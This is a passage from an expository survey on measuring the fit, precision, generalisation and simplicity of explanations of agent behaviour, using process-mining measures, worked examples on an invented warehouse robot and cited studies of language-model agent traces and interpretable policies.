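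The measure also treats a permitted trace as entirely unseen if it differs from a recorded one by a single step. *Entropia* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool with less strict versions of the measure, in which the user sets how many steps a match may skip. In the paper's example, allowing two skips in the model's traces and one in the log's raises precision from 0.776 to 0.833.

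The tool also has a version of precision that compares a model's probabilities with the frequencies in the log, which matters for agents that act partly at random. Suppose we amend D to say that the invented robot either charges or delivers when it has a low battery and a load. Fit and escaping-edges precision are now both 1.00. They would stay at 1.00 if the amended rule added that delivering is more common, even though the robot charged four times out of five.

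In *A comparative study of existing quality measures for process discovery*, Janssenswillen, Donders and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,200 logs from 15 artificial processes and used five algorithms to build 6,000 models from them. They then applied nine quality measures to every model, including four for precision. The four precision measures ranked the models in broadly the same order but gave quite different scores. For example, the negative-event measure gave much lower scores than one based on alignments. Precision scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same measure.

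Even the agreement on ranking may be weaker than it looks. Janssenswillen and colleagues allowed each calculation an hour and one gigabyte of memory, and all nine measures finished for only 49.2% of the models. On the more complex processes, two of the alignment-based precision measures failed about half the time. They failed mainly on overly permissive models, including flower models, because finding the best alignment is hard when almost anything is allowed. The analysis of agreement excluded every model with a missing score, which removed many of the most permissive ones.

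### Rules that name one action

Process miners designed these measures for sequences of steps, but many explanations of agents are rules about situations. *Precision, Fitness, Generalization, and Simplicity as Quality Dimensions for Decision Discovery Algorithms* (2025) adapts the four measures to decision mining, which reconstructs rules from a log of past decisions. Each log entry lists facts and their values, such as an applicant's years of employment. Here, low fitness suggests that the rules are missing elements, and low precision suggests that they are over-specified. The paper demonstrates the measures on environmental permits, not on a learned agent, but its rules have the same form as C, D and E.

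The adaptation changes the meaning of precision somewhat. A flower model is imprecise because it permits too much, whereas an over-specified set of rules may permit very little, but it contains facts or values that the recorded decisions do not support.

When an explanation names exactly one action per situation, escaping-edges precision adds little to fit. It penalises a named action only if the agent never took it in that kind of situation, and the explanation is then wrong at every visit, which fit already counts. Precision can therefore never be lower than fit for such an explanation. For example, fit counts all 19 of C's errors, while precision counts 15. Precision is more useful for explanations that leave several actions open, such as process models, automata and loosely worded text.

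### How finely the analyst describes the situation

A precision score also depends on which situations the analyst treats as the same. Changing this grouping can move Candidate A's score to almost anything from a third to one, even though the log and the three actions the candidate permits stay the same.

| Description of the invented robot's situation | Kinds of situation | Precision of A |
|---|---|---|
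| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Battery only | 2 | 0.67 |
| Battery and hands | 4 | 0.35 |
| Exact sensor readings, different at every moment | 100 | 0.33 |

If the analyst doesn't describe situations at all, every moment counts as the same situation. The robot uses all three actions in it, so A has no unused options and looks perfectly precise. If the analyst uses exact readings, every moment is unique and the robot takes one action in each, so any explanation that leaves a choice open loses points, even where the robot really does vary. Neither extreme is useful, and an analyst can make a vague explanation look precise by describing the situations vaguely.

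Fit can stay high even when an explanation loses useful detail. Cho and colleagues varied how much detail their traces kept, from the name of each tool down to only who produced each message. For one coding agent, the coarsest setting cut the number of distinct symbols from 18 to 2. Replay fitness stayed at 0.999 or above at every setting. But on four datasets where the coarsest setting left three symbols or fewer, the automaton became noticeably worse at predicting which runs would fail.

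## Generalisation: whether an explanation holds for behaviour not yet seen

Fit and precision compare an explanation with the log, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know what the agent will do next. Generalisation measures whether the explanation holds for behaviour not yet seen, which may come from new runs of the same agent under the same conditions, the same agent under new conditions, or a different agent. A good score in one of these cases is weak evidence about the other two.

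### Testing on fresh decisions

The most direct method is held-out testing. An analyst builds the explanation from one part of the record and scores it on the rest, or on behaviour the agent produces later. Suppose the invented warehouse robot makes 50 more decisions at the same site. The battery is high in 40 of them, and the robot's hands are empty in 20 of those and carrying something in the other 20. The battery is low in the remaining 10, and the robot's hands are empty in 8 of those and carrying something in 2. The robot charges whenever the battery is low.

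| Candidate (invented robot) | Fit on the log | Fit on 50 fresh decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A: any of the three actions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: the list of recorded moments | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C: pick up or deliver | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| D: charge when the battery is low, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| E: charge when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 |

B had perfect fit and perfect precision on the log, but its exact sensor readings never recur, so it does not apply to any new moment. A passes because it permits everything, so a generalisation score needs to be read alongside a precision score.

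D's rise from 0.99 to 1.00 means little. If the robot still delivers one time in five when it has a low battery and a load, it will charge on both of two new occasions 64% of the time. The new sample also contains only ten low-battery decisions. An explanation that was wrong about a quarter of such decisions would have a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

D and E remain tied because, in the new decisions too, the lamp was lit exactly when the battery was low. More data from this site won't separate them unless the lamp breaks.

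### Estimating generalisation from the log alone

Sometimes an analyst has no data to spare. Buijs and colleagues estimate generalisation from how often each part of a model comes into use when they replay the log:

generalisation = 1 − average over all parts of 1/√(number of uses)

The idea is that a part used many times has had many chances to go wrong. A part used only once may reflect an accident, and the system probably does other things at that point too. They take the square root because they consider going from 1 use to 10 a bigger improvement than going from 10 to 100. A part's penalty is 1 after 1 use, 0.32 after 10 and 0.10 after 100. It never reaches zero, so no finite log gives a score of 1.

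Their parts are the nodes of a process tree, a diagram that combines actions with operators such as "in sequence" and "in parallel". For the invented robot, we can treat each rule as a part and count each logged decision it reproduces as a use. D's rules for charging, picking up and delivering then have 19, 40 and 40 uses.

generalisation of D = 1 − (1/√19 + 1/√40 + 1/√40) / 3 = 0.82

E also gets 0.82, A gets 0.90, C gets 0.84 and B gets 0. B's score is right, but C scores higher than D, although C did worse on the fresh decisions. C has no rule for charging, so it has no rarely used part to lower its average. Adding a correct rule for an uncommon situation can therefore reduce the score. Buijs and colleagues write that frequent use makes them more certain that a part is correct or incorrect, so the formula measures how much evidence there is about each part, not whether that evidence supports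 it.

They call generalisation the most difficult of the four dimensions to express. Their three circles suggest that this is because it depends on the system's full behaviour, which nobody can list, so every measure has to use a substitute. One counts the different actions that followed each state, on the reasoning that a state with many visits and few different actions will probably not produce a new one. Another trains a neural network to generate traces like those in the log and treats its output as the system's behaviour. Polyvyanyy and colleagues review these measures in their paper on bootstrapping and report that existing measures fail to satisfy the seven properties that process miners agree on.

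Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa (2022), in *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery*, propose a measure that checks whether a model follows patterns observed in the log. It works even when the model does not fully fit the log, a case they describe as a problem for earlier measures. This matters for explanations of agents, which usually do not fit the whole log. There are still few measures to choose from, and Karunaratne, Polyvyanyy and Moffat (2024) add that few tools support them.

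### Breeding new traces from old ones

Bootstrapping is a statistical technique that treats a sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. Plain resampling of a log would never produce an unseen trace, so Polyvyanyy and colleagues add a step borrowed from genetic algorithms:

1. Take two traces that contain the same short run of actions, and swap everything after it. This gives two new traces.
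2. Repeat this for many generations, and draw large sample logs from the old and new traces together.
3. Measure the model's precision and recall against each sample log, and average the results.

In the example with 66 traces, crossing *abbbcf* with itself can give *abbcf*, the system's trace that was missing from both the log and the model. The model's true precision and recall against that system are both 0.867. Measured against the log alone, they are 0.791 and 0.935. With 100 sample logs of a million traces each, the bootstrapped estimates are 0.897 and 0.908, both closer to the true values.

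They also tested the method on 60 process graphs, which they treated as the true systems. They generated 100 traces from each, built a model from those traces, and compared the estimates with the true values. For the twelve systems in the paper's table, the bootstrapped precision was always closer to the true value than the precision against the log, though sometimes not by much. In one case, the true precision was 0.71, and the estimates were 0.24 against the log and 0.32 with bootstrapping. They acknowledge that recall was 1.00 every time, so the experiment can't show whether the method would detect a model that misses future behaviour, which is usually the main worry about generalisation.

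Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the truth as the samples grow, but only if the last action alone determines what can come next and the log contains every pair of consecutive actions that the system can produce. An agent with a memory or a battery breaks the first condition. For example, if the invented robot makes nine deliveries between charges in each of two traces, breeding can join all nine from the first trace to the last eight from the second, which gives seventeen deliveries on one charge.

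*Generalization Estimation in Process Mining* reports that bootstrapping helps when the log represents the system poorly, but can move the estimate further from the truth when the log is already highly representative. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly how representative the log is before deciding whether to bootstrap, and the paper proposes a way to approximate this from the log.

### What positive examples cannot settle

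A larger log doesn't always help either. Gold's 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, considers a learner trying to identify a language, meaning any set of strings, so a set of traces counts as one. The learner sees only strings from the language, one at a time, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if its guesses at some point become correct and never change again. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed for every language in the class.

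The proof constructs a sequence of strings that misleads the learner. Suppose the infinite language contains one delivery, two deliveries in a row, three, and so on. The learner first sees "one delivery" repeatedly. It must eventually guess the language that contains only that string, because this is one of the finite languages it is supposed to identify. The learner then also sees "two deliveries" until it guesses the language with those two strings, then "three deliveries", and so on. The complete sequence contains every string of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

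A log of permitted behaviour can therefore never show that an explanation permits too much. Candidate A agrees with every log the invented robot could produce. It is less clear what else the theorem implies. Johnson (2004), discussing its use to argue that children must have innate knowledge of language, notes that views differ about what exactly it shows. The theorem also requires exact identification from any order of presentation, while an analyst may accept an approximate explanation built from randomly sampled runs.

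An analyst can avoid Gold's obstacle by considering fewer explanations. If the number of action names is fixed and only the last action determines what may follow, there are finitely many possible automata, so the obstacle does not arise.

Negative examples also help, and a log implies them if the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, because each logged action then rules out all the others. Veronese and colleagues use this when they extract rules from their warehouse agents. For each logged decision, the rules must be able to produce the chosen action without producing any of the others. These negative examples give no information about situations outside the log, and they can mislead when the agent acts partly at random, as the invented robot did when it had a low battery and a load.

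### An automaton that replays unseen runs

Cho and colleagues restrict the class of explanations in this way. After reducing each run of a language-model agent to a sequence of symbols, they build an automaton in three steps:

1. They put all the sequences into a prefix tree, in which two runs share a path for as long as they begin the same way. The tree accepts only what it has seen, much like candidate B.
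2. They merge all states that the same last symbol leads to. In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two search states become one, which creates a loop from search to edit and back. The automaton can now accept orders that are not in the log.
3. They delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The automaton has one state for each symbol plus a starting state, which gives between 7 and 43 states on the twelve datasets. Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the traces and replayed the other 20%. On every dataset, it could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in a held-out trace on average. Memorising whole runs could not have achieved this; on SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, for example, the 2,000 traces follow 1,730 different paths. An older algorithm, RPNI, merges few states when it has no negative examples. On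 SWE-agent it produced 59,510 states and replayed about 65% of the held-out steps, while the 25-state automaton replayed 99.9%.

But another algorithm in the comparison, EDSM, merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, and it scored 1.000. So an explanation like A can also replay new runs almost perfectly. Precision tests showed that the automaton rules out much more than such an explanation does, but it accepts runs that stop at any point, so it can't detect an agent that stops halfway.

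Predicting the next symbol is a harder test. When Cho and colleagues used the automaton to do this on held-out SWE-agent runs, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for always guessing the most common symbol. A small neural network given up to 50 earlier symbols was right 85.0% of the time, so the agent's next step evidently depends on much more than its last one.

The paper also calculates how many runs such an automaton needs. If each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, the chance of missing a particular one in N independent runs is at most (1 − p)^N. Adding up these chances over all r transitions gives a sufficient number of runs for seeing every transition with probability 1 − δ:

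N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

For the 51 transitions in SWE-agent, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 693 runs. The guarantee does not cover transitions rarer than p, which could include the ones an auditor most wants to know about. Replay fitness on SWE-agent passed 0.99 after 240 runs, but rare commands kept adding new states until about 1,200 runs.

### New conditions

A held-out run usually comes from the same tasks and surroundings as the rest of the log, so it doesn't test an explanation under new conditions. Veronese and colleagues extracted rules from agents in a warehouse grid of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves, two of them requested at any time. They then scored the same rules on traces from a version with one requested shelf and from two versions with 80 shelves in a grid of 20 by 10. The activation rate (the share of the agent's actions that the rules also recommend) fell most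 in the larger grids.

The rules transferred better in Veronese and colleagues' other task, where two agents guard one of two landmarks from a third agent that is not told which one is the target. They tested the rules with the landmarks placed in a square half as wide as in training, and in one twice as wide. The rules' activation rates changed less than in the warehouse. They conclude that these rules generalise well, but changing the distances between the same few objects is a milder test than the warehouse one, which more than doubled the number of shelves.

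A fall in activation rate doesn't show what went wrong. The rules may have described a habit that only made sense in the small warehouse, or the agent may have started to act erratically in unfamiliar surroundings. In goal misgeneralisation, for instance, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. An explanation that only describes sensible behaviour would miss this, so an analyst should check how the agent performs in the new conditions before rejecting or trusting the explanation.

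### One automaton for four language models

Cho and colleagues built a single automaton for each of the three domains in tau2-bench (airline, retail and telecom) from the traces of four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each automaton had a replay fitness of 1.000 for every model, which bears on whether an explanation of one agent holds for another.

This perfect score is not very surprising, because merging states never removes a transition, so the automaton accepts nearly everything that any of the four models did in the training traces. Adding a fifth model's traces would make it even more permissive. The better test is to build an automaton from one model's traces and replay the other models' traces on it. Average fitness was then 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, compared with 0.999 or more on the model's own runs.

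These single-model results give some support to Cho and colleagues' interpretation that the surrounding software shapes the steps more than the model does. The finding that the four separate automata share most of their transitions also supports it somewhat. Some of these transitions are rules of the benchmark. For example, the customer has to reply to the agent's message before the agent can call a tool. Automata also transferred badly between datasets, with fitness between 0.00 and 0.51, although different tool names must account for part of that.

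Alternatively, the description may be too coarse to tell the models apart. The symbols omit the content of tool calls, and every message to the customer becomes the same symbol. On tau2-bench, even successful and failed runs produced automata with the same structure, and replay fitness predicted failure no better than chance. Replay is therefore a poor way to establish that two models behave alike.

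Cho and colleagues also say that the models differ only in their transition probabilities, but for an agent that acts partly at random, those probabilities are its policy. A model that checks a customer's identity in 99% of refunds could have the same automaton as one that checks it in 60%.

Cho and colleagues' failure predictors, which use features such as visit counts, error rates and message lengths, pick up differences between the models. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictors averaged 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model, and 0.786 when trained on one model and tested on another, with a score of 0.54 in the worst pairing.

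The two readings are compatible. The surrounding software probably fixes much of the order in which tools come into use, and the symbols leave out much of what the models do differently within that order. The automaton therefore seems to generalise across these four models as a description of the possible steps, but not of how any one model chooses between them.

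## Simplicity: how the size and difficulty of an explanation are measured

An explanation has to be small enough to use, so analysts also measure simplicity. Someone who wants to know when the invented warehouse robot charges, for example, won't read candidate B's 100 entries. Analysts count an explanation's parts, count the bits needed to write it down, or time people using it. These measures often disagree, partly because each depends on the terms available for writing the explanation.

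### Counting parts

The most common measures count rules, tree nodes, automaton states or input features. For the invented robot, A has one rule or entry, C has two, D and E have three each, and B has 100. A ranks as the simplest because it leaves everything out, so a count is only useful for comparing explanations that do about the same job.

Many studies of agents measure simplicity by counting the nodes in a decision tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, for example, treats smaller trees as more interpretable. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that a reader follows only one branch to work out an action. If Bastani and colleagues' two Pong trees, with 769 and 7,967 nodes, were balanced, a single decision would take at most 9 comparisons in the smaller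 tree and 12 in the larger. The larger tree would take much longer to read in full, but only slightly longer to use for checking one move.

The average path length of a decision tree is not a reliable measure of how difficult the tree is to use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), people took an average of 31.6 seconds with a tree of medium average path length and 30.9 seconds with one of high average path length. The standard errors were two to three seconds, so the experiment can't rule out a modest difference.

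In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "parsimony" for measures that count the entities in an explanation. They warn that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a very complex entity counts the same as a trivial one.

Buijs and colleagues use a count adapted to process trees:

simplicity = 1 − (duplicated actions + missing actions) / (nodes in the tree + different actions in the log)

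A tree that contains each action exactly once scores 1. Candidate C, written as the tree "pick up, then deliver", has three nodes (two actions and the operator that joins them) and lacks one of the log's three actions, so it scores 1 − 1/(3 + 3) = 0.83. A tree that puts all three actions in parallel, allowing any order, has five nodes and scores 1.00. C loses points for leaving out charging, which its fit already reflects.

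Buijs and colleagues require that quality measures not overlap, and they admit that this measure breaks the rule, because duplicating or leaving out actions can improve fit or precision. They keep it mainly to express the user's preferences. The score is also relative to the log, so a tree with 40 different actions scores 1.00 if each appears once, however hard it is to read.

### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in an agreed code. Suppose a code has eight words for the invented robot's situations and actions, so each word takes three bits. C needs four words ("empty, pick up, carrying, deliver"), or 12 bits. D and E need six words each, or 18 bits each. If one set of exact sensor readings takes 20 bits, B needs 100 × (20 + 3) = 2,300 bits.

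Unlike a count of parts, description length depends on the size of the vocabulary. Picking one word out of eight takes three bits, while picking one out of 1,024 takes ten. Sparse autoencoders describe a neural network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of these descriptions by the number of active features, so a bigger dictionary doesn't count as added complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length stopped features from splitting into narrower ones when this was unwanted, and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

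### The same explanation in different terms

Any count of parts or bits depends on the language of the explanation. "Battery low" is a single condition if the language has that term. If the language has terms only for raw readings, the condition might be "voltage below 22 while the motors draw less than 5 amps, or voltage below 21 while they draw 5 amps or more", which takes four comparisons. The lamp could also need a long formula if the robot can recognise it only from camera pixels.

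| Terms available (invented robot) | Conditions for charging in D | Conditions for charging in E |
|---|---|---|
| "Battery low" and "lamp lit" | 1 | 1 |
| "Lamp lit", voltage and current | 4 | 1 |
| "Battery low" and camera pixels | 1 | Perhaps 50 |

D and E are equally simple in the first language, E is simpler in the second, and D is simpler in the third, although the robot is the same throughout.

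In *ReShap*, the decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man use 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This explanation is short, with only three comparisons, but the reader can't tell what feature 13 stands for. Counting tree nodes also leaves out the network that computes the features, where much of the complexity now lies. The paper's spacecraft-landing task avoids this problem because its features are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

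Kohler and colleagues compare policies written in different languages by translating them into a common one. They trained roughly 40,000 policies to imitate neural-network agents, using linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. For the simpler control tasks, they then rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out in sequence. They used the program's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read in full, and its running time per action as a proxy for how hard it is to work through one decision. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different. With it, trees ran faster than neural networks, but some networks were smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

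These scores broadly agree with earlier user studies, but that is only indirect evidence that they track human difficulty, because no people took part. Even when explanations share a common language, their size also depends on the vocabulary they use. For the Atari games, the policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels, and a tree over pixels would probably have been much larger.

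### Why Kolmogorov complexity does not settle the matter

Kolmogorov complexity looks like a way to avoid choosing a language. The complexity K_U(x) of an explanation x is the length of the shortest program that produces x in a programming language U. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov published in 1965. The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program makes it a U program, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

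The constant c hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can determine which of two short explanations counts as simpler. Two explanations are certain to keep their order in a new language only if their complexities differ by more than 2c. An interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, while C and D are probably only a few bits apart. Someone could also design a language that encodes their preferred explanation in a single bit.

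We can put an upper limit on c for two programming languages by writing interpreters between them. But nobody can write an interpreter between Python and the concepts a particular reader knows, so the constant that matters most for explanations is unknown. K is also uncomputable in general, so analysts have to use upper bounds, such as the size of a compressed file.

The theorem doesn't cover rule lists and decision trees, because they cannot express every program. A rule list without definitions must repeat the formula for a low battery in every rule that uses it, so the extra length from lacking the term grows with the number of those rules.

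### How concentrated an attribution is

Feature attributions can differ in simplicity even though they have no rules to count. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez start with the number of inputs that get a non-zero score, but this count doesn't reflect how evenly the scores are spread. Attributions of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 have four non-zero scores, and so do four attributions of 0.25, but the first set is much easier to summarise. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, can express the difference as an effective number of inputs, which is about 1.3 for the first set and 4 for the second.

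Entropy depends only on the attribution scores, so a wrong attribution can score as very simple. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose effective complexity, which also depends on the model. They fix the k inputs with the highest scores, let the others vary, and find the smallest k that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance.

We can apply this measure to the invented robot, ignoring the lamp and using the log's frequencies. If we fix the battery at low and let the hands vary, the robot does something other than charge about 9% of the time, so the decision to charge has an effective complexity of 1 at a tolerance of 10%. A decision to pick up has an effective complexity of 2 at the same tolerance, because fixing only the hands gives an error of 20%. At a tolerance of 25%, it falls to 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the tolerance.

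Wais and Rinderle-Ma, in *Towards a Comprehensive Evaluation of Decision Rules and Decision Mining Algorithms*, adapt the idea to rules by dropping one condition at a time and measuring how many predictions change. A high score means that every condition makes a difference. In their example, a company discards a refrigerated cargo if at least four temperature readings were too high. One algorithm found this rule, which scored 1.00. Another found a rule about quantiles of the temperature and of its changes, which had an accuracy of 0.99 but scored only 0.21. The measure works well here, but it would also penalize a necessary condition that rarely applies.

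Wais and Rinderle-Ma combine two further scores into a measure of readability that penalises long rules, special characters, words missing from a dictionary, many attributes and comparisons between attributes. They asked 13 people to rate nine rules, and readability had correlations of 0.7 to 0.89 with ratings of qualities such as understandability and believability. Nine rules is a small sample, and the participants rated the rules without having to use them.

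### Measuring the reader's effort

Experiments that make people use an explanation give better evidence. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a practice test and met the other criteria. Participants read made-up rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They then had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the situation would alter it.

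| What varied | Range | Added time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | About 6 seconds |
| Lines in the explanation | 2 to 10 | About 1 second |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

New concepts slowed people down most. But Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people had to use every new concept but could skip lines that didn't apply, and this extra work may explain part of the difference. The effect of length is also less certain than the effect of concepts, because it was significant only for the recipes according to the paper's text, but only for the medical questions according to its table.

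Lage and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a repeated concept each time instead of giving it a name. A definition can reduce the description length but still slow readers down, perhaps because they have to look it up. None of the variations had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as time, and the practice test had already removed people who found the task hardest.

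The format of rules can also matter. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 students used several kinds of rule model to make predictions. They took less than half as long with rules that allowed several values in one condition as with rules from two older methods.

People who can predict what a model will do can still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or did not. For nearly all the apartments, every version of the model gave the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

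People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although doing so would have improved their estimates. One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Showing people the formula made them correct this price less, regardless of how many features the model used.

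A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same results. In the fourth experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. An auditor who reads an agent's rules might miss an unusual situation in the same way.

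Both experiments used static predictions, and studies with agents are newer and smaller. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends asking people to predict the agent's next action and recording how long they take, as a stand-in for mental load. It also suggests checking whether slower answers are more accurate, since quick answers may be careless. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents work together. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with these summaries than with a separate graph for each agent, shown side by side. One graph per agent may be simpler to read, but the reader has to work out how the agents coordinate.

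In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the Ms. Pac-Man tree's action in four trials, and recorded their answers, response times and trust. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output. People can answer every trial correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what the features mean, so this tests whether they can follow the tree, not whether they understand the agent.

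### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several qualities of a good explanation. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by their internal mechanisms. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework combines four accounts from the philosophy of science. They developed it partly because two research teams had published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

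| Account | What makes an explanation good |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the observed data probable, makes definite predictions, and is plausible given what we already know. |
| Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, broad and simple, and it predicts new observations. |
| Deutschian, after David Deutsch | It is testable, and nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence. |
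| Nomological | It appeals to general laws. |

They consider the most important virtues of an explanation to be simplicity, success with new observations and being hard to vary. To show why simplicity matters, they describe an explanation that lists every calculation a network performs on an input. The list is accurate, causal and testable, but it compresses nothing and gives the reader no insight.

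Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the appropriate definition of simplicity an open question. Their framework offers parsimony, description length and Kolmogorov complexity as measures, which may rank explanations differently. Its scoring guide ranks the last two above parsimony, but description length needs an agreed code, and Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to an unknown constant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge researchers to agree on a definition so that they can compare explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

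### A sign of truth or a convenience

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that, other things being equal, the simpler explanation is more likely to be correct. They cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who defended this view in 1997. Buijs and colleagues also invoke Occam's razor, but they define simplicity as how easily a person understands the model. By that definition, a long explanation may be as true as a short one but harder to use.

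A good argument for the first view is that there are few short explanations, so a short one is unlikely to fit a long log by luck. At most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, explanations are exactly 18 bits long. One that is wrong about at least 10% of decisions has a chance of at most 0.9²⁰⁰ of fitting 200 independent decisions. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of at least one such explanation fitting all 200 is below 0.02%. For 40-bit explanations, the same product is far above 1, so it doesn't rule out a lucky fit.

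But this argument depends on how few candidates there are, not on their content. Someone could assign the 18-bit codes to 262,144 convoluted explanations before seeing the log, and the guarantee would be just as strong. If they assigned the codes after seeing the log, the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also covers only predictions about similar decisions, so it can't be used to distinguish D from E.

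There are also reasons to distrust simple explanations. Lage and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer them, and participants in Wais and Rinderle-Ma's study tended to find more readable rules more believable. A short, false explanation could therefore be more convincing than a long, true one. And if an agent has learned to act for complicated reasons, the correct explanation will score poorly on any measure of simplicity.

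Simplicity seems to be evidence about an agent's reasons only when the explanation's terms match something the agent computes. D's short rule could describe how the invented robot decides if the robot's network has an internal value for "battery low". But if the network works directly from voltage and current, the rule is short only because English has a phrase for a low battery.

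## Trade-offs: choosing between explanations when the measures conflict

No candidate explanation of the invented warehouse robot is best on every measure.

| Candidate (invented robot) | Fit | Precision | Rules or entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: any of the three actions | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| B: the list of recorded moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| C: pick up or deliver | 0.81 | 0.85 | 2 |
| D: charge when the battery is low, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3 |
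| E: charge when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3 |

Choosing between explanations requires a rule for comparing them across all the measures. An evaluator can add the scores with weights, set a minimum on one measure before looking at the others, keep every explanation that no other explanation beats outright, or convert all the scores into bits.

### Weighted sums

A simple sum subtracts a penalty λ for each rule from the fit:

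score = fit − λ × (number of rules)

At λ = 0.01, A scores 0.99 and D scores 0.96, so the explanation that rules out nothing wins. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because A already has the highest possible fit and the fewest rules. Adding precision to the sum does help:

| λ | A | B | C | D and E | Winner (invented robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −48.00 | 0.66 | 0.49 | A |
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.96 | D and E |
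| 0.0001 | 1.3499 | 1.9900 | 1.6598 | 1.9897 | B |

D and E tie at every λ, and both beat the other candidates for any λ between 0.00011 and 0.32, so only an extreme penalty gives a bad answer here. This range is worth reporting alongside the winner, because a win that holds only in a narrow range depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

If the sum weights fit and precision equally, C never scores best, whatever the penalty. Someone might still reasonably want C, because it is much more precise than A and shorter than D.

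### Thresholds and Pareto fronts

An analyst who uses a threshold might require a fit of at least 0.95, which removes C. Choosing the highest precision then removes A, and choosing the fewest rules removes B, which leaves D and E. If the analyst required a fit of 1.00 instead, one unusual delivery would rule out D and E, and the analyst would choose B. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues face a similar choice with their policy graphs, where a stricter threshold makes the stated intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

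A Pareto front is the set of candidates that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Finding it requires neither weights nor thresholds. For the invented robot, all five candidates are on the front for fit, precision and size, so it doesn't narrow the choice. It would only exclude a candidate such as a version of D with a fourth rule that never applies.

### Two-part codes

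A two-part code measures an explanation by the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation has the smallest total. In the code used earlier for the invented robot, A takes 3 bits (one word), C takes 12, D and E take 18 each, and B takes 2,300.

To correct an error, we have to say which of the 100 decisions it concerns (7 bits) and which of the other two actions the robot took (1 bit). Explanation A predicts no actions, so we have to list all 100 at about 1.6 bits each.

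| Candidate (invented robot) | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 158 | 161 |
| B | 2,300 | 0 | 2,300 |
| C | 12 | 152 | 164 |
| D and E | 18 | 8 | 26 |

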